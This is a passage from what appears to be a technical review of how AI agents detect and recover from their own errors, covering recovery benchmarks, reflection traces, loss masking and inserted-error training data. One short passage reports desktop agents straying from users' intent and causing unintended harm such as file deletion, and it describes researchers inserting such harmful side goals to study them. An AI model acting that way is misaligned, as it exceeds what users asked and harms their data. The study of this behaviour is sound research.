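No model recovered unaided at depth 25. Hu and colleagues attribute this largely to the 20-screenshot limit, because the screenshot of the root-cause step is still available at depth 15, is right at the limit at depth 20, and is gone by depth 25.

The explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. The three strongest models together recovered from 23% of states at depth 0, then 20%, 17%, 13% and 10% at the next four depths. At depth 25 they recovered from none of 19 states, two of which came from GPT 5.5. If the rate had kept falling by about three points from each depth to the next, they would have recovered from about one of the 19 on average, with roughly a one-in-four chance of recovering from none. The weaker models also recovered from none of their 161 states at depth 25, but they had recovered from only 2 of 217 at depth 20, so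 their result is not informative either.

The failures also differ between depths. A failure supplies a state at depth 25 only if its error stayed hidden for at least 25 steps, so the deeper states contain errors that are harder to notice. Hu and colleagues report that the drop from depth 20 to depth 25 also appears among the 180 failures present at both. This comparison controls for the difference in failures, but the states at depth 25 still include five more steps of damage. To show that the screenshot window causes the drop, an experiment would have to keep the depth fixed and vary the number of screenshots. The limit may also matter before depth 25, because an agent that takes over at depth 15 can no longer see the mistake after about five actions of its own.

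### How much of the failure comes from the error

Takeover tests built from failed runs leave out the errors that agents fix in time. *When to Intervene?* examined 1,403 errors in ordinary desktop and web runs by four older models, whether or not the runs succeeded, and found that the agents had corrected 725 of them, often within a few steps. In 172 of these cases, the agent gave no visible sign of having recognised the error. GPT 5.5's 22% recovery rate on OS-RecoveryEval therefore applies only to mistakes left uncorrected in failed runs, not to all the mistakes it makes.

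The tasks are also hard for the model whether or not it starts from an error. GPT 5.5's cases come from 27 tasks that it failed in all three attempts, so it would probably fail a fresh attempt too. To isolate the effect of the error, testers need to measure how often the same agent succeeds when it takes over just before the mistake.

Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for phone tasks in *AndroidFlux*. They restored recorded runs to the step before the first error and to the point just after it, then had different agents continue from each. They counted the first step that failed to advance the task as the first error, though it may be less decisive than a root-cause step. They kept only errors from which recovery was possible. The table shows success rates in percent on the larger of their two sets, which has 312 cases.

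| Agent | Started before the error | Started after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.9 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.2 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.3 | 61.5 |

GUI-Owl-7B lost a third of its successes to the error, but the newer general models lost few and Gemini Flash 3.8 lost none. Most of the newer models' failures after an error were on tasks they would also have failed from the step before it. On the smaller, human-checked set, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost eight points and Gemini Flash 3.8 lost fewer than two. These results are compatible with the desktop ones, because the agents here took over immediately after the error and half of the recorded runs on the larger set had ten steps or fewer. They show that a low recovery rate can overstate the damage from an error.

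Lim and colleagues also tested whether agents recover better from their own errors than from those of others. Of the six models that supplied the errors in the smaller set, only one recovered from its own errors better than all the others did. Which model made the error mattered more. On average, the general-purpose models outside this group recovered from 61% of the errors made by Gemini Flash 3.0 but only 10% of those made by Qwen3-VL-2B. The models whose errors were easier to recover from made more execution errors, which leave the plan intact, while those whose errors were harder took more wrong turns. If this holds on desktops, the ranking of models on OS-RecoveryEval is unreliable, since each model faced a different set of failures.

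Recovery rates also vary from run to run. When Lim and colleagues ran six small agents four times each on the same 80 cases, each agent's recovery rate varied by 2.5 to 8.75 percentage points. OS-RecoveryEval used a single run per state and condition, and GPT 5.5 had only 69 states. A language model judged whether those runs had succeeded. In a check of 245 runs, the judge and human reviewers each passed 29, but only 22 runs were passed by both. These disagreements cancel out in the total but make results for small groups of runs less certain.

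In the phone tests, MobileRun, a framework that adds steps for reassessing the screen and replanning, raised Gemini Flash 3.0's recovery from 40% to 67%. Success from a normal start also rose, from 46% to 80%, so the gain is not specific to recovery. Written reasoning lowered Gemini Flash 3.0's recovery by seven points but raised GPT-5.6 Terra's by eleven. Lim and colleagues credit reinforcement learning on screen tasks for the improvement in GPT-5.6 Terra and in the 32-billion-parameter GUI-Owl-1.5. The 8-billion-parameter version doesn't fit this account, since its recovery fell from 44% to 40% with reasoning.

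The best remedy also depended on when the error occurred. Returning the agent to the step before the error raised success by 9 points for errors in the first three steps, but by only 3 for errors after at least seven steps. Lim and colleagues also left the error in place and supplied the agent's next action, taken either from a run that had recovered or from one that hadn't. The choice made no difference for early errors, but for late ones, success was 6 points higher with the action from the recovered run.

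### Restoring an earlier state

All these tests count a run as recovered if the agent completes the task. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, used a stricter definition that requires the agent to put the computer back as it was before the error. They selected successful desktop runs that succeeded again in three replays. They replayed a run to a chosen step and prompted the same model to take a wrong action there. The run counted as recovered only if the agent restored a nearly identical screen and the remaining actions of the original run completed the task when replayed from that point. The second condition catches changes that a screenshot doesn't show, such as an altered settings file.

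Agents rarely restored the earlier state unless told to. With a limit of two steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 18% and EvoCUA-32B in about 1%. Explicitly telling agents to return and showing them a screenshot of the target state raised the average by about 18 percentage points. Bang and colleagues conclude that the ability is latent, and that models trained heavily on forward progress have less of it.

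The low unaided figures partly reflect how the test defines recovery. An agent that spots a wrong click and reaches the goal by another route fails this test, although it would pass the others. Scores also fell when agents had more steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 27% with a limit of two steps to 6% with ten, probably because it continued the task and moved past the state it was supposed to restore. Like OS-RecoveryEval, the test shows that agents seldom go back unprompted and do so more often when told where to go, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would have finished the task.

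Going back to an earlier state was of limited use in complete runs. When Bang and colleagues added an error detector and a recovery step to Qwen3.5-9B, its success rate rose by about 2 points on average across four ways of describing the target state. With one of those methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 1.5 points, within the variation between runs, and EvoCUA-32B lost 3. Inaccurate restoration caused some of the harm, because agents acted as if they were back in the earlier state.

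### Newer models and agents that call tools

The most recent test covers agents that act through tools rather than a screen. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that ten open-weight models made in successful and failed runs, and had 12 models, including GPT-6.1-sol, continue from them. The errors were silent, meaning that the tool still returned a success message, for example after a model enabled roaming on the wrong phone line. The best model fully recovered in 16% of runs without help, and in 27% when given a description of the error and guidance on repairing it.

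These figures include errors that no agent could have fixed. For 15 of the 129, the environment's code rules out any repair, and for another 57 the researchers neither found a repair nor proved that none existed. On 18 customer-service cases with a known repair, GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered in 13 when it had guidance. Llama-3.3-70B corrected the error in 10 but fully recovered in none, since full recovery also required finishing the task, following the service's rules and telling the user about the error.

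Knowing the error's location helped much less here than on the desktop. In one of the three environments, where agents carry out a series of scripted requests, neither a warning nor the location made much difference. Repair guidance raised corrections from 10 to 70 out of 228 runs, and 37 of those 70 were full recoveries. Location may help more on the desktop because an agent can reopen the right application and read the correct data, whereas an agent that has made a bad tool call may know which call it was but not how to reverse it.

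Strong models recover more easily from faults in the tools themselves. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected tool errors into tasks on a code-hosting site and found that the stronger models already completed the recoverable cases. The prompt gave them the text they had to produce, so they had little to work out beyond handling the fault.

Dokme and colleagues also checked whether agents that completed a task had removed the original error. In an environment of personal applications, 40 of 84 successful runs had left the error in place, sometimes with a duplicate payment still on the account. If recovery were measured only by task completion, all 84 runs would have counted as recoveries.

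## What a reflection trace contains and how a model is trained on it

Developers teach agents to notice, locate and repair their errors by training them on runs that contain reflection traces. The training is much the same as on clean runs, except for one change to the loss.

### One training example

The archive task from the first section can serve as an invented example. The last column shows which parts the student learns to produce.

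| Part of the record | Content | Carries loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Extract the addresses, save them, pack the folder, delete the log | No |
| Correct early steps | Read the log, move to `/tmp`, sort the addresses | Yes |
| Wrong step | Write the list to `reports/ips.txt` while still in `/tmp` | No |
| Steps that build on it | Pack `/srv/app/reports` and list the archive | No |
| Unexpected observation | The listing shows an empty folder | No |
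| Reflection | "The archive should contain `ips.txt`. Packing gave no error, so the folder itself is probably empty. I wrote the list from `/tmp` with a relative path, so it may be in `/tmp/reports`. I'll check before deleting the log." | Yes |
| Corrected action | List the contents of both folders | Yes |
| Rest of the run | Move the file, rebuild and check the archive, delete the log | Yes |

The student reads the whole record. Instructions and observations carry no loss in ordinary imitation either, because the user and the environment supply them. The change is to apply loss masking to the agent's own wrong steps as well. If *a*ᵢ again includes the reasoning at step *i*, training minimises

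−Σᵢ δᵢ log π(*a*ᵢ | *u*, *o*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

where δᵢ is 0 for a masked step and 1 for any other. A masked step remains in the history *h* of every later step, so the student still learns to produce the reflection in response to the error.

### Why the wrong steps carry no loss

Until the agent writes its list, nothing has gone wrong, and a recovery run looks the same as a clean one. Suppose that at this point 80 clean runs use the full path and 20 recovery runs use the relative one. Without masking, training the student minimises −80 log(1 − *q*) − 20 log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gives the relative path. The minimum is at *q* = 0.2, so the student would misplace the file in one run out of five. Masking removes the 20 wrong commands from the sum, which makes the best value of *q* zero.

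The packing step needs masking for a different reason. The command is correct in a clean run, but here it comes after a file was misplaced. Training on it would teach the student to carry on after the error, which is the behavior the example is meant to correct.

The loss is computed on every word of the reflection. *PRO-CUA* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which needs a reward only for the action. The reflection in the table is many times longer than the command that follows it, so most of the loss at that step depends on the wording of the diagnosis.

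### A teacher that corrects the student as it works

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, tested this approach in three text environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop, and school science experiments in SciWorld. They fine-tuned a small open model, LLaMA2-7B-chat, on a random half of 5,618 successful expert runs. This student model could follow the format but still made mistakes. It then attempted the tasks from the other half while a larger model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, checked each step.

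The teacher saw the task description, the history, the student's latest thought and action, and the environment's response. Chen and colleagues told it in the prompt that most steps are acceptable, including exploratory ones that don't advance the task. If the step was acceptable, the teacher answered "YES". Otherwise, it wrote what was wrong and why, what to pay attention to next, and one corrective action. It wrote in the first person so that the researchers could insert the text as the student's own next thought. The corrective action then ran in the environment, and the student continued from there.

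One task was to buy a beige bath brush with a long handle for less than $40. The student found a suitable product but selected green. The inserted reflection was that green didn't match the request, and the correction was to select beige. The student then bought the brush and earned the full reward.

Chen and colleagues kept only successful runs that contained a correction and had at most two marked errors (at most one in WebShop), which left 708 runs. They masked the marked steps and retrained the original LLaMA2 model on these runs and the first half of the expert runs. The table shows average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The "seen" test sets resemble the training tasks, and the "unseen" ones differ from them.

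| Training data | WebShop | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | SciWorld seen | SciWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the expert runs | 0.555 | 0.702 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.541 |
| All of the expert runs | 0.565 | 0.688 | 0.652 | 0.650 | 0.611 |
| Half, plus 708 corrected runs without masking | 0.595 | 0.816 | 0.719 | 0.620 | 0.576 |
| Half, plus 708 corrected runs with masking | 0.618 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.664 | 0.660 |

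The 708 corrected runs helped more than the other 2,800 or so expert runs. Chen and colleagues report an average gain of 9.2% over training on all the expert runs. That matches the mean relative gain on WebShop and the two unseen sets, but the mean over all five sets is 6.8%. Other student models gained less. Average reward rose from 0.583 to 0.589 for Mistral-7B and from 0.657 to 0.670 for LLaMA3-8B, and both got worse on SciWorld.

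The evidence for masking is mixed. It helped on three of the five sets, made no difference on one, and lowered the score on ALFWorld's seen set by 0.1, or 14 tasks out of 140. The average gain over all five was about 0.01. Chen and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld tolerates wrong actions, so a student trained on them may benefit from exploring more widely. Masking mattered far more for the larger student in Lauffer and colleagues' software experiments, possibly because those runs could contain up to 30 student turns before the handover. Chen and colleagues' traces contain at most two marked steps, so there is less wrong text to learn from.

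The mask also covers only the steps that the teacher marked. If the teacher overlooks an error and catches it several steps later, the steps in between still count toward the loss. This would matter more on long desktop tasks, where errors can go unnoticed for many steps.

The order of training also affected the results. When Chen and colleagues trained the student on the expert runs first and the corrected runs afterwards, its reward rose to 0.770 on ALFWorld's unseen set but fell to 0.563 on WebShop and 0.550 on SciWorld's unseen set. They attribute the drops to forgetting.

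### Judging the previous step

In the training data for Chen and colleagues' student model, reflection appears only after an error. Other developers include a judgement of the previous step in the reasoning at every step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for desktop agents in *OpenCUA*. They recorded people carrying out 22,625 computer tasks and allowed them to make mistakes, arguing that flawless demonstrations limit a model's ability to detect and recover from errors.

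Claude 3.7 Sonnet then compared the screenshots before and after each action. Its prompt, reproduced in *CUARewardBench* (2025), instructed it to mark a step as redundant if it was unnecessary, such as a click in an irrelevant place, and as incorrect if it failed to produce the expected change. Steps marked as redundant or incorrect were excluded from the training loss. For correct steps, Claude described what had changed on the screen. It then used its judgements of earlier steps to write the reasoning for later ones, including any recognition of past mistakes.

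A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 17,000 of these runs completed 15.3% of OSWorld tasks with the reflective reasoning and 11.5% with a shorter style of reasoning, a difference of about 14 tasks out of 369. Wang and colleagues conjecture that better self-correction explains the gain. The longer reasoning also contained more planning and more notes on earlier steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflection.

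More text didn't always help. A model trained on a mixture of formats completed 16.9% of tasks when it wrote only a short description of its action, 18.5% when it also wrote its thoughts, and 17.6% when it described the screen as well. UI-TARS, another desktop agent, had done better in its developers' tests with the action alone than with thoughts and action together. Wang and colleagues attribute the different result to the higher quality of their reasoning data.

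### Stating the expected result first

An agent can judge the result of an action more easily if it has already written down what should happen. In *InfiGUIAgent*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a phone agent to state the result it expects from each action and compare it with the next screen before planning further. When adding a contact, for example, the agent might open the Contacts tab and expect a list of names. If a call log appears instead, the written expectation makes the mismatch explicit.

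Liu and colleagues had a larger model add this reasoning to existing runs. They hid the next screen from the larger model while it wrote the expectations, because otherwise every expectation could have been correct and the student model would have had no mismatches to learn from.

This precaution solves only part of the problem. The runs were existing demonstrations of how to do the tasks, so a mismatch would often mean the expectation was wrong and the action was right. Such examples teach an agent to notice surprises but give it little practice in repairing mistakes. *InfiGUI-R1* (2025) later added scenarios built to train error recovery.

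The effect of the format is also unknown, because Liu and colleagues didn't test a version without it. Their 2-billion-parameter agent completed 9% of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a test on a working phone system, compared with 7% for the similarly sized ShowUI-2B.

### Wrong call, diagnosis, corrected call

In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) use a fixed sequence for agents that call tools: a wrong call, a short diagnosis and a corrected call. They broke correct sequences of calls by making a call too early, repeating or omitting one, or corrupting a call's arguments. A language model then wrote the tool's error message.

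In one example, an agent has to organise a business trip to Miami for ten people. It tries to arrange airport-to-hotel transport before booking the flights or rooms, and the tool rejects the call. The diagnosis is that transport depends on those bookings, and the corrected calls book the flights and rooms first.

Su and colleagues trained mainly with reinforcement learning. The reward combined how similar the diagnosis was to a reference text with whether the agent's calls exactly matched the reference calls, and it included a penalty for missing or superfluous parts. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, and prompting the model for a diagnosis with no additional training. The table shows the percentage of broken sequences in a separate test set that Llama-3.1-8B repaired.

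| Version | Repaired on one attempt | Repaired at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Prompt only | 1.5 | 12.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.2 | 16.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 26.4 |

Training helped more than prompting, but even the best version failed on more than 95% of first attempts. On a separate test of ordinary multi-turn tool use, training raised the model's accuracy from 5.1% to 7.1%. Su and colleagues didn't train a version that skipped the diagnosis, so these results don't show how much the reflection text contributed. They also don't show whether the agent can notice a silent error, since the examples include a response that points to the fault.

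### A separate error detector

*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses separate modules to detect errors. A generator chooses an action on a phone screen. A rule-based verifier then rejects the action if it is invalid or leaves the page unchanged, and a trained judger rejects it if the new page doesn't help with the task. After a rejection, the agent goes back to the previous page, and a module called the reflector chooses a new action. The reflector is trained to output only the new action, without a written diagnosis.

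Wu and colleagues trained the judger on recorded correct actions as positive examples and the generator's mistakes as negative ones. They trained the reflector on all the actions the judger rejected and a fifth of those it accepted. The accepted actions taught the reflector to leave a correct action unchanged when the judger wrongly rejected it.

On Mobile3M, a collection of recorded phone tasks, the full system reached the target page in 54.1% of tasks, compared with 48.5% for the generator alone. Almost all of this gain depended on seeing the result of an action. When Wu and colleagues replaced the page after the action with the page before it, marked to show what the agent had done, the gain fell from 5.7 points to 0.7.

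In Wu and colleagues' breakdown of individual actions, about 195 of every 1,000 were wrong. The detectors caught 85 of these and missed 110, and they also rejected 28 correct actions. The reflector repaired 24 of the 85 and spoiled 8 of the 28, for a net gain of 16 correct actions. The reported repair rate of 38.9% seems to include correct actions that the reflector left alone. For the wrong actions that the detectors caught, the rate was 28%.

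*Q-Reflector* (2026) uses a separate, compact model as its detector. The model writes the conditions that should hold before and after an action, then judges whether the change on the screen was a valid step. The surrounding program decides whether to continue, retry, recover or stop.

### What makes the agent pause

Checking every step can catch silent errors, but it takes more time and text than reflecting only after a visible failure. The two approaches can be compared directly in BacktrackAgent, whose verifier catches only invalid or ineffective actions and whose judger assesses the result of every action. The verifier alone raised success by 0.3 points, and the judger alone raised it by 5.2. On these tasks, reflecting only after a visible failure misses most of the errors worth correcting.

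Chen and colleagues similarly argue that fixed triggers, such as repeated actions or reaching the step limit, detect only a few kinds of error. An agent that waits until the step limit may also have too little context left to finish the task.

A third option is to let the agent learn when to reflect. In *ReGRPO* (2026), the agent can choose to write a reflection as an extra step between a failed action and its correction. Chen and colleagues' student has no separate trigger for reflection. It writes a thought at every step, and its training data contain ordinary thoughts after acceptable steps and reflections after wrong ones, so it has to learn from the observations which to write. Only about a fifth of its training runs contain a reflection, and those have one or two each. This keeps the overhead low but gives the student few examples of when to reflect.

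If an agent writes a 150-token judgement at each of 60 steps, it produces 9,000 extra tokens, compared with 450 if it reflects only three times. If every judgement stays in the history, each step's input includes all the earlier ones, which adds about 265,000 input tokens over the run. Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping only a short description of each past action. In their tests, keeping the full thoughts brought no benefit and made training less efficient. However, with only short descriptions, an earlier diagnosis is lost unless the agent repeats it in its later reasoning.

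Wu and colleagues found that their full system took about twice as long per step as the generator alone. The judger added 0.8 seconds per step and the reflector 0.13, because the reflector runs only after the judger rejects an action. Most of the added time therefore went to checking actions, many of which were correct.

Chen and colleagues give no token counts but acknowledge that reflection can lengthen runs. Even so, their student finished within the step and context limits in 75.4% of runs, compared with 70.7% after training on all the expert runs. *BEAP-Agent* (2026), a desktop agent that records earlier states, backtracked in 35.8% of tasks. Backtracking took an average of 2.7 steps per attempt and reached a valid state in 65.5% of attempts.

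An agent has to reflect before it takes an action that can't be undone, such as deleting the log. In *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), before acting, an agent checks its plan against a list of common planning errors drawn from past runs, including unchecked requirements, poor choices of tool and superficial reading of sources. It also makes a new plan when progress stalls. The method uses prompts and doesn't train the agent, but on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, it outperformed prompting methods in which the agent reflects only after a failure.

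### Hint stripping

A teacher can write a useful reflection only if it finds the fault. Strong models recovered more often in Hu and colleagues' desktop tests when told where the error was, so giving a teacher the same kind of help should produce more usable examples. The student won't have that help when it works alone, so developers can remove it from the example before training. This is hint stripping. With a hint *z*, the teacher generates its response from

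*a*ᵢ ∼ π_teacher( · | *u*, *o*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁, *z*)

and the student minimises −log π(*a*ᵢ | *u*, *o*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), with no *z*.

In the archive example, the hint might be that the list went to `/tmp/reports`. If the hint stayed in the student's context, the student could copy from it to predict the reflection. Without the hint, the best evidence for that location is in the history, where the agent moved to `/tmp` and then used a relative path. To predict the reflection well, the student has to learn to connect the empty archive with those steps.

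Su and colleagues do this without using the term. The model that drafts their diagnoses sees the correct call next to the broken one, while the student sees only the broken call and the error message. Human annotators then edit the drafts. Other methods also give extra information to the model that writes the reasoning. When Claude wrote the reasoning for OpenCUA, Wang and colleagues showed it the recorded action, with a red marker where the person had clicked. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) describes giving models extra guidance about the task when they annotate an agent's errors.

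The technique works only if the student could have found the fault without the hint. If another program had moved the file, nothing in the history would show it, and the student would learn to state causes it has no evidence for. Su and colleagues kept a diagnosis only if it correctly described the difference between the broken and correct calls. This ensures that the diagnosis is accurate, but not that the student could have worked it out from the conversation.

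Chen and colleagues gave their teacher much less extra help. It saw the same history and observations as the student, plus some general notes on each environment, so its reflections could use little information that the student lacked. But it also had to find each error itself, and they acknowledge that some of its reflections and corrections may be inappropriate.

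## Recovery data made by inserting errors

A reflection trace has to respond to an error, but strong teacher models make few of the simple mistakes that smaller student models make. The quickest fix is to deliberately insert an error into a run that is going well.

### How insertion works

In the archive task, a developer could replay a successful run up to the point where the agent writes its list, then issue the command with the relative path instead. The machine runs it, and the file ends up in `/tmp/reports`. A teacher takes over, finds the file and finishes the task. If the verifier accepts the result, the developer keeps the run and masks the inserted command.

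The developer could also leave the agent's action alone and corrupt the output it gets back. For example, the packing command might work normally while a script replaces its output with a warning that the disk is full. The agent then has to check or retry, but it has nothing to undo because nothing on the machine is wrong.

Inserting errors takes little work, partly because nobody has to search for them afterwards. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) restarts an agent at a randomly chosen step with an instruction to make a particular kind of mistake. If the run then fails, the method labels that step as the decisive error, without human annotation.

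Developers can also choose what errors to insert, which helps when the important ones are rare. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) identified 158 actions in ordinary desktop runs where the agent strayed from the user's intent without being attacked. Only about a sixth of these caused unintended harm. Because such cases were too rare to collect at scale, the researchers inserted harmful side goals, such as deleting a file, into normal runs and checked each result by hand.

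A related method uses errors that occur naturally. *SciAgentGym* (2026) runs planned sequences of scientific tool calls and, when a call fails, keeps it in the training data, followed by a corrected call. This gives real error messages but less control over which errors appear.

### AgentRefine: invented worlds

*AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to generate the whole run, including the environment. Starting from a short description of a person, the model writes a small world with places, objects, a task and a list of allowed actions. It adds irrelevant places and objects to make mistakes likely. It then writes both sides of the interaction, as in a tabletop role-playing game, with a game master who describes what happens and flags mistakes, and a player who thinks, acts and corrects them. A checking program sends the run back if the player fails the task or corrects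 fewer than two errors.

Fu and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 64,000 of these runs, masking the incorrect turns. The 8-billion-parameter Llama completed 14.4% of tasks in SciWorld, which it had not seen in training. The same model trained on Agent-FLAN, an earlier agent dataset, completed 1.1%.

The versions in that comparison differ in much more than the errors. A more closely matched comparison used 8,000 runs per version and measured average progress through the tasks in five text environments. Progress was 42.0% with the errors and corrections, and 35.2% for a version trained on newly generated runs without them. When the student also learned to produce the incorrect turns, progress fell to 28.2%, lower than with no recovery data. Masking those turns mattered far less in the previous section's text-environment experiment, where runs had at most two marked errors.

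Fu and colleagues also reworded the allowed actions in ALFWorld without changing their meaning. The model trained on Agent-FLAN's data, which came partly from ALFWorld, fell from 67.2% success to between 1.5% and 52.2%, depending on the wording. The AgentRefine model stayed between 44.8% and 54.5%. It had never trained on the original wording and had seen many more kinds of environment, so the corrected errors in its training data may not explain its stability.

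The method looks weaker when compared with general-purpose models. Fu and colleagues started from base versions of Llama 3, which have not been trained to follow instructions. At 70 billion parameters, Meta's instruction-trained version matched or beat theirs in all five environments, scoring 42.2% against their 17.7% in SciWorld. The results show that training on corrected errors helps a base model, but they don't show that it improves a model already trained to follow instructions.

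Some of the corrected turns also had no error. Human annotators reviewed 50 turns that GPT-4o had marked as wrong and found nine acceptable. Training on corrections of such turns could teach an agent to abandon good actions.

### GUI-Reflection: a new goal for an old run

On a phone, an example of recovery needs a screenshot taken after the mistake. *GUI-Reflection* gets one from existing successful runs, without operating a phone. A language model rewrites the goal so that a recorded action becomes wrong. For instance, if someone opened the alarm page to set an alarm, the new goal might be to start a timer. The tap is now a plausible mistake, and the next recorded screenshot shows its true result. The model then writes a reflection and adds either a correction or a press of the back button. The researchers made 17,557 examples this way.

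They made another 15,394 examples by keeping the goal and inserting a useless action, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page. This doesn't change the screen, so the existing screenshot can be used both before and after the action.

The researchers trained InternVL2.5-8B, an open model that reads images, and tested it on the harder tasks in their own phone environment. After the same further training on its own successful actions, the model completed 14.6% of the tasks without these examples and 23.6% with them. Replacing that further training with a method that also corrects the model's own mistakes raised success to 34.7%. A final version completed 34.5% of AndroidWorld tasks, close to the 33.0% completed by UI-TARS-7B, whose training relied on human annotation.

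The same project found that ordinary training on screens can make a model worse at noticing errors. Models saw the screens before and after an action and judged whether it had achieved a stated purpose. The original model recognised 51% of the failures. After ordinary training, it recognised only 22%, while the share of successes it accepted rose from 74% to 94%, so it had become much more likely to judge that an action had worked. Adding practice at this judgement and two related skills raised recognition of failures to 94%. That last figure is probably too high, because the researchers made the test questions in much the same way as the practice ones.

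### TermiGen: real commands in real containers

In *TermiGen*, Zhu, Nie and colleagues (2026) inserted errors while the model was working. They generated more than 3,500 terminal tasks, each in its own isolated container, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work through them. At each step, the model had a 20% chance of being told to make a realistic mistake, such as misreading the state, mistyping a command, assuming that a missing tool exists, ignoring a requirement or skipping a check. At the other steps, it had to advance the task and repair whatever had just gone wrong. Runs averaged 25.5 turns, so a typical run had about five inserted errors, sometimes several in a row.

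In one run, the agent had to find a password that satisfied the rules in a file. The inserted command made the solver stop with a message that `>=` was not declared. The model explained that the file specified a logic for text only, but its rules compared lengths, which also requires whole numbers. It then reran the solver with a logic that covers both.

After training on 3,291 runs, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B completed 31.3% of the tasks in TerminalBench, up from 4.5%. Most of that gain comes from general terminal practice. When Zhu and colleagues trained on 800 runs with inserted errors, the score was 25.0%, compared with 21.8% for training on 800 runs without them. The runs without inserted errors still contained a few accidental mistakes, so the comparison measures the value of adding more errors. The 3.2-point difference is modest, since the full models' scores varied by one or two points between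 test runs.

Keeping only successful runs, as is usual, did not help here. Training on the 2,040 runs that passed every test gave 25.0%, and adding the 1,251 that failed some or all of them gave 31.3%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the failed runs come from harder tasks and still contain sound local repairs. The larger dataset may also have helped.

They also measured how much is lost when a language model generates the machine's replies. With 800 runs in each case, the score was 22.5% with generated replies and 25.0% with real ones. An audit of 50 runs with generated replies found wrong observations in 26% of them. Some gave a false cause for a permission error, which could teach an agent to use administrator rights when the problem is the file path. AgentRefine carries the same risk because GPT-4o writes every observation.

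### PALADIN: failing tools

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, trained agents on faults in their tools. They inserted failures such as timeouts and malformed replies into runs from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, and cut each run at the failure. GPT-5 then wrote the recovery. This gave more than 50,000 runs, with a tag before each corrective step. Training minimises

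*L* = *L*(whole run) + λ*L*(text after a recovery tag)

where both terms are the usual −log π loss and λ sets how much extra weight the corrective steps get.

The finished agent also has a bank of more than 55 failures, each with a recommended response. When something breaks, the agent looks up the closest match. The advice is to wait and try again if a service is overloaded, and to stop and report the problem if the access key is invalid.

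Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 21.8% of inserted failures before training, 48.6% after training without the bank, and 79.8% with it, so more than half of the improvement came from looking up the answer. The other three models that Vuddanti and colleagues trained also did worse without the bank, by 15 to 28 points.

These rates may not carry over to real services. GPT-5 wrote the training recoveries, simulated the tools in the tests and graded the results against a list of expected responses. Vuddanti and colleagues also report success on kinds of failure left out of the bank, but the four recovery rates for those failures match those on the main test to the decimal, so it is unclear whether they were measured separately.

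### NoisyAgent: noise during reinforcement learning

With reinforcement learning, nobody has to write recoveries from inserted faults, because the agent must find its own to earn the reward. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used their version of this approach, NoisyAgent, to train Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters in simulated service environments. A language model made some users vague, contradictory or long-winded. It also replaced some tool replies with errors, and shortened others, padded them or added wrong information.

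The agent attempts each task 64 times, with noise in at most half of the attempts. Chen and colleagues calculate the weights separately for noisy and clean attempts. Otherwise, a sensible attempt that failed because of a bad tool reply would be penalized by comparison with attempts that never received one. They increase the noise once the success rates of the two groups differ by less than five points.

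*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) adds user and tool noise to existing agent tasks. On this benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with noise averaged 25.9% success across six domains, compared with 22.1% for the same model trained without noise. On the original tasks, the averages were 29.9% and 28.6%. The larger model showed similar gains.

The method needed a mixture of clean and noisy attempts. When every attempt contained noise, success on noisy delivery tasks was 13.3%, lower than the 16.0% for training without noise and the 21.5% for the full method.

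The test and the training both divide noise into user and tool problems, and some of the same researchers worked on both projects. *AgentNoiseBench* lists intermittent faults and faults that appear only with certain inputs as future additions.

### Agents' mistakes and outside faults

| Work | What goes wrong | Whose error | Where the next observation comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Wrong actions in a text world | The agent's | GPT-4o writes it |
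| *GUI-Reflection* | Wrong or useless actions on a phone | The agent's | An existing screenshot |
| Zhu and colleagues | Wrong commands and skipped checks | The agent's | A real container |
| Vuddanti and colleagues | Timeouts, service errors, bad replies | Mostly the tool's | GPT-5 writes it |
| Chen and colleagues | Unclear requests, faulty tool replies | The user's or the tool's | A simulated tool, with some replies altered |

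Even when an inserted error is presented as the agent's own, a stronger model or a script produced it, so the student trains on mistakes it did not make.

None of these projects trained a model on one kind of error alone and measured its recovery from the other. The nearest evidence for transfer is NoisyAgent's gain of 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger on tasks without added noise, where the remaining errors are mostly the agent's own. The gain could come from better recovery, fewer mistakes, or clearer communication with users, since the trained agent wrote about twice as much to them.

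Evidence from agents without recovery training gives little reason to expect broad transfer. *When to Intervene?* found that agents were better at recovering from an error if they had already recovered from one of the same type in the same run, but it found only limited evidence of a benefit across types. The remedies also differ between types. For example, retrying a call won't move a misplaced file.

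### Are inserted errors realistic?

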